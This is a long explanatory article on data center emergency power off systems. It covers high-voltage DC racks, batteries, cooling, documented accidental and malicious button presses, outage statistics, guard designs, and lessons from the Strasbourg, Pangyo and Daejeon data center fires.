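W.Media's *1MW IT rack coming soon, thanks to Google* reports that Google expects machine learning to need more than 500 kilowatts per rack before 2030, with the power equipment and battery backup outside the rack. Google, Meta and Microsoft are working on a shared design. A tutorial at Hot Chips (2025), a processor conference, described the design as using conductors at either 0 and 800 volts or plus and minus 400 volts. In the second arrangement, one conductor is 400 volts above ground and the other is 400 below, so there are still 800 volts between them.

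Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, explains that a "sidecar" rack converts the building's alternating current to direct current and feeds one or more racks in the same row. The servers no longer need their own power supplies, which leaves more room for processors.

An EPO can still turn off such a row by cutting the supply to the sidecar, but only if there is no battery downstream of the sidecar. A battery that feeds the 800-volt conductors directly could keep several racks running after the supply breaker opens, so the EPO would have to trip a breaker between the battery and those racks.

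That breaker must be rated for direct current. When a breaker opens under load, current continues for a moment as an arc through the air. Alternating current in the US falls to zero 120 times a second, which helps put the arc out. Direct current doesn't fall to zero this way, so an ordinary alternating-current breaker may fail to interrupt an 800-volt direct-current circuit safely.

A missed battery is also more dangerous at 800 volts. Contact can kill, whereas a person with dry hands would usually survive touching a 48-volt bus bar, though a short circuit could still burn them badly. However, an 800-volt battery is far above the 50-volt threshold that EC&M described, so it would need its own disconnect within sight.

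Some designers want to go further and distribute direct current through the whole building. AAP's *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision*, an announcement from the Open Compute Project, mentions work on such a system. Such a building might have no alternating-current breakers at the UPS outputs for an EPO system to trip, so the designer would have to redesign the EPO system to disconnect the direct-current feeders.

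This equipment falls within the codes' definition of IT equipment, which covers anything rated up to 1,000 volts. But Kelly Nicolello of UL Solutions has asked the NFPA 75 committee to give 800-volt systems "immediate attention" if the NEC doesn't deal with all their hazards.

### Batteries for the whole site

Some data centers also have battery storage that serves a whole building or campus. It can smooth the site's demand on the grid or carry part of the load during an outage. Vincent (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* that the AI chip designer NVIDIA now has a program that sets technical requirements for these systems. Tesla, LG and Hitachi Energy are among the companies taking part.

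A battery of this kind is upstream of a single hall's EPO, like the grid or a generator. If the battery connects to the site's main switchgear, the hall's EPO opens breakers that disconnect the servers from it, and it continues to feed the other halls. Pressing the hall's button does not make the battery itself safe, so a crew fighting a fire at the battery would need to use the disconnects there.

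This storage is becoming harder to distinguish from a UPS. Nicolello complains that data centers increasingly use battery energy storage "while calling them UPS". He has proposed that any UPS with more than 20 kilowatt-hours of lithium-ion batteries follow NFPA 855, the standard for stationary energy storage. A related proposal would require these units to be at least 3 feet from each other and from walls, unless fire tests supported a smaller gap.

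The threshold is low for a data center. With five minutes of backup, every battery cabinet in the Argonne hall would hold more than twice that amount, so the rule would apply to all of them if they used lithium-ion cells. These proposals would reduce the chance of one cabinet setting fire to the next, but they wouldn't change what the EPO disconnects.

### Heat and coolant after the pumps stop

Dense AI racks produce more heat than air cooling alone can remove. According to Lee Kaiser, the fire protection contractor, systems that pump a mixture of water and glycol through metal plates on the processors typically serve racks of 50 to 100 kilowatts, and systems that use a refrigerant serve racks of 100 to 300 kilowatts. In the water-based systems, a coolant distribution unit circulates the liquid and transfers its heat to the building's cooling system. Google is sharing its design for such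 a unit through the Open Compute Project, according to Converge Digest's *Google pushes 1 MW AI rack power architecture and liquid cooling blueprint*.

It isn't clear whether an EPO has to stop the coolant pumps. NFPA 75 requires a means of disconnecting dedicated heating, ventilating and air conditioning (HVAC) systems. It covers coolant systems in a separate section, which currently requires only an alarm for loss of liquid. A designer could reasonably conclude that the fans must stop but the pumps may keep running. Pumps don't spread smoke or feed air to a fire, so there is less reason to stop them unless there is a leak.

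If the pumps and processors stop together, the remaining heat is modest, because a processor produces heat only while current flows through it. The danger is that the pumps stop while in-rack batteries keep the processors running.

As a rough calculation, suppose a 1-kilowatt processor sits under a plate containing 500 grams of copper and 50 grams of water. Warming the metal and water by 1°C takes about 400 joules, and the processor produces 1,000 joules of heat every second. With the water standing still, the temperature would rise by about 2.5°C a second, or 40°C in 16 seconds, while the batteries could last for 90 seconds or more.

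If the cooling pumps stop while batteries still power the racks, the processors will probably shut themselves down abruptly, but it is better not to rely on this. A designer can have the EPO stop the batteries and the pumps together, or keep the pumps running for as long as the batteries do. At UC San Diego, overheating after a cooling failure can trigger the EPO, but this solves the problem only if the EPO cuts every source of power in the racks.

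The coolant can also reach the batteries. Kaiser warns that water sprayed onto lithium-ion cells has caused fires, and that regularly connecting and disconnecting cooling hoses makes a spray more likely. Kaiser has proposed requiring protection for battery modules near the server connections. Macaulay has separately proposed requiring leak detection and hose fittings that don't drip. Pressing the emergency power off button doesn't drain the pipes or discharge the cells, so a leak can remain dangerous after the servers lose power.

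### What happens to the data

When a server suddenly loses power, the contents of its main memory, and of the faster memory attached to AI processors, soon disappear. Files it has finished writing to a hard disk or solid-state drive remain.

A finished AI model is a set of files, and it survives on any drive that holds a copy. A model in training exists partly in memory. The company saves the model's state to storage at intervals, and pressing the emergency power off button erases any training done since the last save. If the company saves every hour, the loss would be up to an hour of work, and about half an hour on average. Copies in other halls or buildings are unaffected.

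Data still being written to storage is more vulnerable. Part of a file may remain in temporary memory after a program has sent it to the storage system, and losing power at that moment can leave the file incomplete. Databases commonly keep a log so that they can undo or finish interrupted changes when they restart.

The small battery Celestica describes is meant to protect data at this stage. It keeps the storage controller running for five seconds after the power fails, even though the drives have gone offline. The controller can recover quickly if power returns, and otherwise the battery lasts long enough for it to save the data it was holding.

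A battery in a server rack could likewise give the servers 90 seconds or more to save their work. This helps only if the racks that hold the storage and network equipment have batteries too. Otherwise, that equipment loses power as soon as someone presses the EPO button, and the servers can't save data to drives that are already off. An EPO that immediately stops the in-rack batteries makes the room safe sooner but removes this chance to save data.

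Drives can also survive a fire or flood that follows the shutdown. NFPA 75's explanatory notes advise disconnecting wet or smoke-damaged equipment at once, partly because voltage makes contaminants stick to the circuit boards. The notes say even fully submerged equipment can be restored. They warn against running disks or tapes before they are cleaned, since dirt can wreck the drive and destroy data that survived the power cut.

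## Accidental and malicious activations

None of the best-documented EPO shutdowns was a response to a fire. In California, a technician pressed the button to cause harm. At an online backup company and at New York's subway control center, somebody apparently pressed it by mistake. In 2026, electrical work in another room triggered the EPO signal at a data center in Minneapolis. Power returned within about two hours each time, but the services that depended on it took longer to recover, in one case a full day.

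### The grid operator in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) manages most of the state's electricity grid and runs part of its wholesale power market. At 11:23 pm on Sunday, April 15, 2007, a contract system administrator at its data center in Folsom broke the glass over an EPO button and pressed it. *Admin Faces Prison for Trying to Axe California Power Grid* (McMillan, 2007) reports that the administrator was in a dispute with co-workers and had learned minutes earlier that CAISO had revoked his computer privileges.

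The computers that handled market data lost power. CAISO couldn't communicate with the electricity market for about two hours, according to UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007). The separate system that operators use to control the grid kept running, and no customers lost electricity. CAISO restored the markets by 3:00 am and the last of the computers by 6:00 am, according to its news release *Suspect Arrested Following Dual Incidents at California ISO* (2007). McMillan gives the total cost as about $14,000, far less than the millions of dollars that people in the industry usually warn about.

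It's unclear how much worse the outage could have been. The Los Angeles Times' *Alleged saboteur of power grid gained access despite warning* reports that the FBI believed the same act at a time of peak demand, such as a summer afternoon, could have disrupted the grid across the western United States. CAISO replied that its redundant systems prevent any single action from affecting the grid. Neither was neutral, since the FBI was building a criminal case and CAISO was defending its reputation. The button didn't stop the grid-control computers, which supports CAISO. But the outage didn't test what would happen on a hot afternoon when power is short and a grid operator needs the market much more than it does at midnight on a Sunday.

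The glass cover protected against accidental activation, but access control failed. The administrator's employer had asked CAISO days earlier to keep him out of the building, and CAISO had withdrawn only some of his access.

The next day the same man emailed a threat, and CAISO evacuated about 500 people from its three buildings. CAISO moved control of the grid to a second center within minutes. According to its *Attachment to CEO Report* (2007), the two incidents together had virtually no material impact. The man pleaded guilty that December.

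### The security guard at Backblaze

Backblaze, a file-backup company, had a little over 5,000 hard drives in a data center at the time of its EPO outage. Its *Don't Push That Button* describes how one of the data center's security guards came in at 7:35 pm and the door slammed. The jolt opened the protective cover on an EPO switch, which set off an alarm but left the servers running. The guard pressed the button, hoping to silence the alarm, and cut all power to that zone.

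The data center restored power by 8:03 pm. Backblaze's public web pages were back within minutes, but customers couldn't sign in to their accounts until the next morning, and the company expected the last of the storage to return that evening. The company could have restarted everything much sooner but chose to check every system first, which seems reasonable for a business that holds other people's backups.

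The alarm on the cover was meant to prevent this kind of accident, on the assumption that anyone who heard it would know to leave the button alone. But someone who doesn't know what the button does may think that pressing it turns off the alarm.

### The missing cover in New York

New York City Transit runs the subway from its Rail Control Center. At 8:25 pm on August 29, 2021, the electricity supply dipped for a fraction of a second, and several pieces of mechanical equipment in the building stopped. At 9:06 pm, while staff were working to restore the equipment, someone pressed an emergency power off button. Everything connected to one power distribution unit (PDU) lost power, and about half of the subway system stopped.

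Two engineering firms that investigated a New York City subway breakdown found a "strong possibility" that someone had pressed the power off button by accident, because its plastic guard was missing, according to AP's *NYC subway breakdown blamed on power off button being hit*.

Staff didn't reset the PDU's breakers until 10:30 pm, 84 minutes after the button was pressed. Resetting a breaker is quick once someone knows which one has tripped. Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* reports that HDR, one of the firms, blamed the delay on how the center organized its maintenance staff and on the lack of a proper power-monitoring system. The control center was back to normal at 11:15 pm.

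Train service took even longer to recover, and WABC's *Gov. Kathy Hochul on 'unprecedented' subway outage* (2021) reports that it fully resumed at 1:29 am. The outage did not affect the third rail, which powers the trains, so stranded passengers still had lights and air conditioning. Some walked into the tunnels anyway, beside the live rail, and the transit agency had to cut power to four trains. More than 500 people left their trains, on their own or with rescuers.

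The button controlled only one PDU, so equipment with a second supply from another PDU would probably have kept running. The investigators recommended adding alternate circuits for all equipment in the building where feasible.

The transit agency initially gave a different explanation. Three days after the outage, Norwood News' *MTA shares preliminary findings of recent subway power outage investigation* reported that the backup generators had failed to take over and the batteries had run out at 9:14 pm. The engineers later traced the loss of power to the button and put the time eight minutes earlier.

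### A signal from the landlord's electrical room

At 1:53 pm on August 6, 2026, both UPSs shut off together at MIN1, a Minneapolis data center where Cologix rents space to customers. Customers there lost power, and some in other Cologix buildings lost their connections because their traffic passed through MIN1.

In an incident report to its customers, Cologix (2026) traced the shutdown to an old EPO circuit. The wiring ran from both UPSs to a panel in a shared electrical room, which the landlord controlled. An outside worker was doing electrical work there, and contact inside the panel completed the circuit. Both UPSs received the same signal and shut down as they would in a real emergency, so having two didn't help.

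Power was back to normal at 2:48 pm, and at 3:36 pm customers began reporting that their service was working. Staff and the UPS manufacturer's team identified the old circuit the following morning and disconnected it from both UPSs a few hours later. Cologix now controls all EPO signals at the site.

An inventory of every wire connected to the UPSs' EPO inputs might have prevented this outage, but a button cover would not have. The repair also removed a way to shut the site down, so Cologix would need to be sure that neither the building's fire plan nor an inspector relied on it.

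### Power comes back before service

| Case | Time until power returned | Time until service returned |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2007 | About 2 hours | Up to 3 h 37 min for the markets, 6 h 37 min for all systems |
| Backblaze | 28 minutes | Minutes for the public web pages, about a day for everything |
| New York, 2021 | 1 h 24 min | 2 h 9 min for the control center, 4 h 23 min for the trains |
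| Cologix, 2026 | 55 minutes | 1 h 43 min until customers began reporting service |

The California figure for power is McMillan's estimate of how long the data center was down, so the electricity itself may have returned sooner.

The delay after the power returned had a different cause each time. Backblaze was checking disks, and some of its customers waited about 50 times as long as the power was off. In Folsom, 20 technicians had to bring the market systems back, and in New York the trains couldn't move while people were walking in the tunnels. Operators will therefore greatly underestimate the disruption from a false press if they count only the time needed to reset the breakers.

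### Buttons that people take for something else

An EPO button is often beside an exit, where people also look for the button that opens the door. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017), a talk for engineers, calls the EPO "infamous" for this confusion. It warns that EPO buttons from before the 2011 code change remain in use and that staff have to be able to tell them from door buttons.

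*Averting Disaster With the EPO Button* (Miller, 2007) retells a story from Richard Sawyer, a data center consultant. A delivery person trying to leave a data center at a financial institution that managed $3 trillion pressed the red EPO button instead of the gray door button. The institution lost hours of computing.

Network operators have traded similar stories in a mailing-list thread titled *Don't press the big red buttom on the wall!* One contributor remembered a group of computer centers with large black buttons beside many of the doors. At one center, the button beside an ordinary door was the EPO. A visiting team member pressed it on the way out and destroyed a job that had been running all day and all night. The team had ignored a rule that long jobs must save their progress every 20 minutes.

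The thread began with a more serious accident, in which a contractor working on a Saturday night at Washington, DC's emergency call center pulled a power shutoff switch by mistake. The city had no 911 telephone service for almost an hour. In another contributor's story, a technician wearing a backpack knocked the safety cover off a switch, panicked, and set off the EPO while trying to put the cover back. A third contributor described a false release of fire-suppression gas that also cut power to the machine room. Refilling the gas cost about $10,000.

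Some sites have had more than one such outage. A healthcare data center managed by Tom Roberts lost power through its EPO on Easter Sunday 2003, as clinical software was going into service, according to TechTarget. It lost power the same way in 2008, when a faulty bypass failed to prevent the shutdown.

### What share of outages?

There appears to be no reliable current figure for the share of data center outages that EPOs cause. The most direct numbers, which Sawyer collected from UPS manufacturers and Miller published in 2007, are more than 20 years old. One manufacturer recorded 20 EPO incidents between January 2002 and June 2003, or 13 percent of all UPS failures in that period. Another found that the EPO accounted for 26 percent of failures due to human error.

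Neither number is a share of all outages. The first leaves out every outage that began with software, the network or the cooling. As a very rough conversion, if power problems cause 45 percent of outages and UPS failures are about 40 percent of those, then 13 percent of UPS failures would be a little over 2 percent of all outages. The manufacturers also had some incentive to blame the button, since the alternative was often a fault in their own product.

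A much larger number comes from a follow-up to a 2010 industry survey. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Unplanned data center outages slightly less common, but still a challenge* reports that 48 percent of respondents who knew the cause of their outages cited "accidental EPO/human error". That category includes every kind of human mistake, such as unplugging the wrong cable, so theSHARE due to EPOs alone can't be determined. Respondents could also name more than one cause, since 55 percent cited UPS battery failure, the most common one.

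According to the hosting company 365 Data Centers, the research firm Ponemon later attributed 22 percent of unplanned outages to accidental and human error, the same share as in its 2013 survey. This is probably lower than the 48 percent figure because it counts outages rather than people who mention a cause. Neither figure counts EPO activations separately.

The Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) has the best recent data. It reports that power was the main cause of 45 percent of operators' most recent serious outages, down from 54 percent a year earlier. Its list of the seven most common causes of major power outages does not include the EPO. UPS failures are the most common cause on the list, at 39 percent, and the least common accounts for 8 percent.

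That suggests EPO outages are uncommon but doesn't rule them out. Uptime published only the top seven answers, and an operator whose EPO had shut off the UPS might have chosen "UPS failure" or "controls failure". Uptime also treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a separate cause, and 92 percent of its survey respondents thought human error had contributed at least slightly to their outages.

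The sample is also small, since only 96 operators answered the question about their most recent outage. If EPOs caused one in every hundred outages, there would still be a 38 percent chance that none of the 96 outages was caused by an EPO. Very large AI data centers barely appear in these surveys because most opened recently. Donnellan and colleagues write that the frequency and causes of failures at such sites are not yet well understood.

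Texas A&M's *Data Center Uptime* logs downtime at two data centers and doesn't list an EPO press as the cause of any outage. The newer data center has had no unscheduled downtime since its records begin in 2017. The older one had four unscheduled outages between 2013 and 2025, which the university attributes to a failed breaker, a failed UPS, failed capacitors and a wiring problem. The log gives no causes for the older site's outages between 2004 and 2009. In 2022 the university disconnected one PDU from the EPO system, but the log doesn't give a reason.

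### Why the stories are a poor guide

People retell stories about a guard pressing the big red button for years, and are less likely to retell one about a worn-out capacitor. A thread collecting such stories can include hundreds of sites without counting the sites where nothing happened. Some of the people telling these stories also wanted the rule changed. Sawyer gave his talk, "EPO: A Data Center Heart Attack Waiting to Happen", at an AFCOM conference in March 2007, the year AFCOM began its campaign against the requirement.

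Sawyer also told that audience that "a large number" of EPO activations were sabotage, but Miller reports no figure to support this. The California case happened a month later, and a contributor to the mailing list recalled an employee who hit a UPS disconnect button while leaving a job. Examples like these don't show what percentage of activations were sabotage.

Other EPO outages never become public, since companies have little reason to announce that a visitor turned off their servers. Uptime's most accurate database of incidents is confidential, and Uptime rates the accuracy of public reports as "poor". Early reports can also miss a real EPO press, as happened with New York's outage. So these accidents are less common than the stories suggest, but the official counts may miss some of them. A fair guess is that they cause at most a few percent of serious outages at sites with EPO buttons,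 though the evidence is too limited to rule out a higher figure.

### Covers, alarms and second steps

Clause 11.4.5.4.1.5 of NFPA 75 and its counterpart in the electrical code allow guards against accidental presses but don't describe them. A padlock would probably break the rule that the controls must be readily reachable in a fire. Backblaze considered locking its switches and concluded that this "would obviously defeat their purpose".

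A hinged cover is the simplest protection. It stops elbows, backpacks and carts, and it makes a person take one more action before pressing. Covers need inspection, since the New York control center was supposed to have one but it was missing on the night of the incident. They also need to be the right kind, and a new cover can be tried on a spare switch first. After one accidental outage, a contributor to the mailing list bought an apparent safety cover for the EPO switch that was really a latch to hold the switch down until someone reset it. The staff found out when a colleague tried to demonstrate how hard the switch now was to press by accident and turned off the power again.

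Sawyer recommended making activation "a positive, intentional multi-step action", with an alarm on the cover. The alarm warns anyone who opens the cover by mistake before they press the button. After the Backblaze outage, it seems wise to put a sign next to the cover saying that the button shuts down the room and, if true, that closing the cover silences the alarm.

Sawyer advised posting signs in the language that the cleaning crew speaks, and showed a picture of a button whose only protection was a Post-it note reading "do not touch". A better label would describe what the button does, such as "Emergency power off: stops all computers and cooling", so that a delivery person would know it isn't the door release.

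Training has to reach people who don't work on the computers. The incidents in the manufacturer's figures that Sawyer cited often involved vendors, delivery people and cleaners, and the Backblaze case involved a security guard. An operator could cover the subject in the few minutes it takes to sign in a visitor.

Another option is for the button to sound an alarm and cut the power ten seconds later unless someone cancels the shutdown. The delay would matter little to a fire crew that is still on its way, but ten seconds is a very long time for someone receiving an electric shock. An operator would need the AHJ to approve the delay, and might reasonably want one button that cuts the power immediately.

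Sawyer also suggested separate buttons for the PDUs, the cooling and the supply from the UPS. One mistaken press would then do less damage, but a firefighter in a smoky room would have to find and press all three.

These measures do much less against sabotage. An angry employee presses the button the same way as an authorized person in an emergency, so a cover can't stop one without stopping the other. Sawyer recommended cameras as a deterrent. Promptly removing access, which CAISO had done only partly, would have mattered more in Folsom. A backup site also limits the disruption a shutdown can cause.

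### Trading false trips against failures

The rates in this example are invented, because real ones don't seem to be available. A hall has six EPO buttons, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of a false press in any year, independently of the others. One button would go about 200 years between false presses. Over ten years, though, the hall has 60 button-years of exposure, and the chance of at least one false press is:

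1 − 0.995^60 ≈ 0.26, or 26 percent

With two buttons instead of six, the overall risk would be about 10 percent. With six buttons and covers that halved the risk at each, it would be about 14 percent.

About 0.3 false presses can be expected in the hall over ten years. If each costs $1 million, the expected loss is $300,000. One in five of Uptime's respondents reported that their latest major outage cost more than $1 million. Covers that halve the risk would save $150,000, far more than six covers cost, and would hardly slow anyone down in a fire.

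These rates are also compatible with a clean record like Texas A&M's. Its two data centers have a combined 22 years of explained history. If each had six such buttons, the chance of no false press in those years would be 52 percent.

Covers reduce mistakes by people. A designer can also protect against faults in the wiring by requiring two contacts to close before anything trips. In a circuit that trips when a contact closes, the designer puts the two in series, so that current reaches the trip coil only through both. One contact that closes by itself then does nothing. The drawback is that both must also work in an emergency. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing when someone needs it, the chance that the pair fails is:

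1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or about 2 percent

The table compares this with other arrangements. It assumes that each contact has a 0.5 percent chance of closing falsely in a year, that a false closure lasts until the next yearly inspection, and that the contacts fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of a false trip in a year | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One contact | 0.5% | 1% |
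| Two in series (both must close) | 0.0025% | 2% |
| Two in parallel (either is enough) | 1% | 0.01% |
| Three contacts, any two of which must close | 0.0075% | 0.03% |

Requiring any two of three contacts gives most of the benefit in both directions, but it needs more parts, more wiring and more testing.

The weak point of a two-contact design is the assumption that the contacts operate independently. If both sit behind one button, a person who mistakes it for the door release closes both at once, so the second contact gives no protection. Preventing that mistake requires two separate actions, such as pressing two buttons. Even then, a confused guard trying to stop an alarm might press both. At Cologix the signal came from contact inside a panel, so a second contact in a different place might well have prevented the outage.

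Whether the extra failures are acceptable depends on how often someone needs the button in an emergency. If that happens once in 100 years in this hall, raising the chance of failure from 1 percent to 2 percent adds about one chance in 1,000 of a failed emergency shutdown over ten years. If the second contact prevented nearly all of the 0.3 false trips expected over that period, the operator would avoid about 300 false trips for each additional failed emergency shutdown.

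Many operators would accept that exchange, but they receive nearly all of the savings, while the added risk falls on technicians touching live conductors and on fire crews. The risk is smaller if the extra contacts are at the buttons, since someone whose button fails can try the one at the next exit. If the contacts are in the shared relay panel, a failure there disables every button in the hall.

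## Cutting the power during real fires

A slower or less reliable button matters more if data centers often have real fires, but the available counts are poor. *Clearing the smoke when fire strikes*, an article in the data center trade publication DCD, put reported fires at about 1.5 a year. Only 65 percent of the reports described real fires, or about one a year. The others were misreports or cases where something else set off the fire suppression system. With thousands of data centers, that rate would mean far less than one fire per site per century. The true rate is probably higher, because companies have little reason to report a small fire that staff put out themselves.

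DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* gives the most recent count, using data from the Energy Incident Register, an online database. The headline figure combines fires with power failures, so it doesn't show that fires alone have doubled. The register's entries can rest on news reports. For example, its editors published *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut*, about an unrelated accident, as a provisional entry based on one news report, and they recheck it automatically as more sources appear. The count of incidents will rise if companies build more data centers or reporters cover them more, even if each building is as safe as before.

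### Why fire crews want the power off first

Water conducts electricity, so a firefighter who sprays live equipment risks a shock through the stream or the wet floor. BEA-RI, France's industrial accident investigator, notes this risk in its report on a fire in Strasbourg, *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022). Crews can't safely start using water until someone has removed the electrical danger.

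At a data center, BEA-RI lists three jobs: stopping the main supply, keeping the generators from starting, and waiting for the batteries to discharge.

The people who cut the power during a fire are rarely electricians. EC&M's *How the 2026 NEC Is Changing Worker Safety* notes that first responders often encounter electrical systems they aren't qualified to work on. They have no time to study a wiring diagram, so they want one labeled control that shuts off every power source and that they can reach without passing the fire.

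### Strasbourg, 2021

The French cloud company OVHcloud had four working buildings at its Strasbourg site (SBG1 to SBG4) and was building a fifth. Early on March 10, 2021, fires broke out at almost the same time in two ground-floor rooms of SBG2, one holding batteries and the other a UPS. BEA-RI reconstructed the events that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | The fire alarm sounds |
| 00:42 | OVHcloud calls the fire service |
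| 00:58 | The order goes out to cut the site's power |
| 00:59 | The first crew arrives and sees electrical arcs in the power room |
| 01:13 | OVHcloud's staff cut the backup supplies to SBG2 |
| 01:28 | They cut the backup supplies to the other three buildings |
| 01:50 | The grid company cuts the supply from a substation upstream |
| 02:14 | SBG2 is completely on fire and still has live circuits |
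| About 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate |
| 03:28 | No current remains on the site |

Making the site safe took about an hour and a half from the order, and it took two and a half hours until no current remained. The local fire service was less confident that the current had gone even by the later time. According to its report, as quoted in press coverage copied to the network operators' mailing list NANOG, the UPS inverters still had current at 03:28. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* quotes the same report on arcs more than a meter long around the power room's outside door.

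BEA-RI found several reasons for the delay. The site had no general cut-off that was easy to reach in a fire. Its own electrical substations were too close to the burning building to operate safely. The grid company had to cut the supply from farther away, and its team arrived 35 minutes after the fire service called. The generators would have started automatically when the grid supply stopped, so OVHcloud's staff first had to disable them. The batteries went dead last. The grid company estimated that they would last about 20 minutes after everything else was off, but nobody had a precise figure during the fire.

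A quicker cut-off would have given the crew at least half an hour before the fire took over the whole floor above, but it's doubtful that it would have saved SBG2. The building had wooden floors, openings that let air and smoke move freely, and no sprinklers. The only hydrant supplied less than 1,000 liters a minute. The fireboat that eventually helped contain the fire had two water cannons that could each deliver 4,500, but it didn't arrive until almost 3 a.m. A faster shutdown might well have reduced the damage next door in SBG1, where the fire destroyed four rooms.

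An American-style EPO in each server room wouldn't have been enough either, since the fire started in the power rooms. A button that shut down the UPSs and tripped the battery breakers would have removed the 20-minute wait for the racks to lose power, but the cables bringing grid power into the burning rooms would have stayed live until someone opened a switch farther upstream. BEA-RI concluded that an operator needs to be able to isolate a data center from the grid without waiting for an outside company. It also pointed out that sprinklers can put water on a fire early, before anyone cuts the power, without exposing firefighters to electrocution.

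### Pangyo, 2022

On October 15, 2022, lithium-ion batteries caught fire on the third basement level of a data center in Pangyo, south of Seoul. SK C&C ran the building, and its best-known customer was Kakao, a South Korean internet company whose services include messaging, payments and transportation.

The gas suppression system worked but had little effect on the batteries, so the crew needed water. Cha, in *[Q&A] Lee Jong-ho*, reported the government's finding that the power was cut to prevent electrical leakage during spraying. According to *Failure Event*, an entry in a database of battery accidents kept by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, the fire department cut power to the whole building. None of the accounts gives the time the shutdown took or mentions one control for the whole site.

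Jeong Cheong-rae, who chaired the parliamentary committee responsible for technology, visited the site the day after the basement fire. According to Asia Economy's *Jeong Cheong-rae*, he blamed the outage on the decision to cut the power, which stopped the servers from the second floor upward.

That explanation is incomplete, because the fire was already damaging the power supply. Heat had stopped some of the UPSs, according to Cha. Kang reported in *SK C&C Data Center Was Vulnerable to Fire from the Design Stage* that Kakao's main cable ran along the ceiling directly above the burning batteries, and that the generators, UPSs and batteries were all on one floor. Someone who knew the building might have kept a few more servers running by opening only certain breakers, but the benefit would have been limited because so much of the backup equipment was beside the fire.

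### Daejeon, 2025

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs the government's computer systems. After the Pangyo fire, it decided to move the lithium-ion batteries at its Daejeon center from the computer rooms to the basement. On September 26, 2025, workers doing that job started a fire on the fifth floor.

The first failure to cut the power came before the fire. South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, found that unregistered contractors were dismantling the battery racks without fully cutting the power to them and hadn't properly insulated the cable ends (Financial News, *BAI*, 2026). The auditor presumes that sparks between two racks started the fire. A room EPO isn't designed to prevent this kind of accident; prevention depends on workers isolating the equipment they are handling.

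The second failure came after the fire started, when staff did not follow the center's manual. It told them to cut power to the computer room and bring waterproof sheets before firefighters arrived. They did neither, and instead asked the crew to avoid using water. They were concerned that water might damage the computer network, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The gas system had failed to stop the fire, and the reluctance to use water delayed the firefighting, according to Asia Economy's *Financial Services Restored*.

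The computer room burned out completely. All 709 government systems at the center stopped, and full recovery took 95 days, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper from South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). Most of these systems were not in the fire. Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* reports that the authorities shut down 551 of them as a precaution against heat damage. Shutting down servers helps protect them but does much less to protect a fire crew, because the cables running to the racks are still live.

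The published findings on Daejeon don't include how long it took to isolate the room or which power sources stayed live in the meantime. They do show that the crew lacked basic information. A lawmaker told a parliamentary hearing that firefighters learned only 54 minutes after dispatch that the batteries and servers shared a room, according to Asia Economy's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025). The fire service's record of the building didn't list lithium batteries. Five months earlier, the service had asked to inspect the center, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone.

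### What disconnection does for a burning battery

Two of these three fires began in lithium-ion batteries. An EPO does little to stop such a fire because cells in thermal runaway make their own heat. They also release oxygen, which is one reason flooding the room with suppressant gas works poorly.

ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, describes a fire that began after operators had disconnected the battery. At a site with 212 containers of lithium-ion batteries, staff disconnected one container from its power sources at 7:20 a.m. It began to smoke at 10:00. They isolated all the other containers and called the fire department, but flames appeared half an hour later. Around noon, the fire spread to another container 15 centimeters away. These containers were far larger than a data center's battery cabinets, but the cells inside a cabinet can heat one another in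 the same way.

Disconnecting a battery early can still help. It stops a charger from pushing current into a damaged cell, and it may prevent a short circuit elsewhere from overheating healthy cells. But if the battery's cooling or monitoring runs on the same supply, disconnecting the battery could turn those off too.

In a battery fire, an EPO helps mainly by cutting power to the surrounding equipment, which crews need before they can use large amounts of water. The batteries themselves stay charged. BEA-RI advises that gas or powder may be useful when the fire is outside the batteries, but that large amounts of water both extinguish and cool a battery in thermal runaway. Lee Jong-ho, the science minister at the time of the Pangyo fire, called water the most effective method.

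Other kinds of battery reduce the danger. Many operators now prefer lithium-iron-phosphate or lithium-titanate cells, which are safer but take up more space for the same energy, according to Uptime Institute (2025). Lee suggested that lead-acid batteries would ease the concern about water. They are less prone to internal short circuits, but the lead-acid batteries in Strasbourg still kept the site live after the grid and generators were off.

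### What fire crews have to go on

At the time of the Pangyo fire, South Korea's fire service had no procedure for data centers. An official told Cha's briefing in December 2022 that a draft was out for comment and would probably be final by January. The crew at the later Daejeon fire still didn't know where the batteries were. In October 2025, the acting head of the National Fire Agency announced inspections of public and private data centers to check whether batteries and servers were in separate rooms. The agency also promised to record high-risk materials in the building reports that crews use.

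American guidance is also incomplete. Kelly Nicolello of UL Solutions told NFPA in January 2026 that NFPA 1, the association's general fire code, had "yet to address" data centers. Neal and colleagues' advice to save the EPO for an immediate threat to life makes sense for a small fire but could lead a crew to wait too long to use it in a large one.

EC&M reports that the 2026 NEC now requires an emergency shutoff 20 to 25 feet from electric vehicle chargers, except at one- and two-family homes, so that firefighters can cut the power without approaching a burning car. The code sets no such distance for a data center's EPO. Distance mattered in Strasbourg, where the substations had switches but they were too close to the fire to use.

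### Trained staff or a button

Operators who dislike the EPO argue that trained staff who know the site and have a good procedure can isolate a fire more precisely, opening only the breakers that feed the burning equipment so the other halls keep running. BEA-RI notes that cutting a data center's power can stop services, some of them vital, for thousands of users. A crew may therefore also find it easier to ask for a small shutdown early than a total one.

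The Pangyo fire gives this argument some support, because cutting power to the whole building stopped servers well away from the fire. The Strasbourg fire gives it more support. OVHcloud's staff had no emergency procedure to follow, but they cut SBG2's backup supplies 15 minutes after the order, while the grid company needed 52 minutes to cut the main supply. BEA-RI counts the staff's technical help among the factors that limited the damage. They would presumably have been quicker with a procedure and a switch they could reach.

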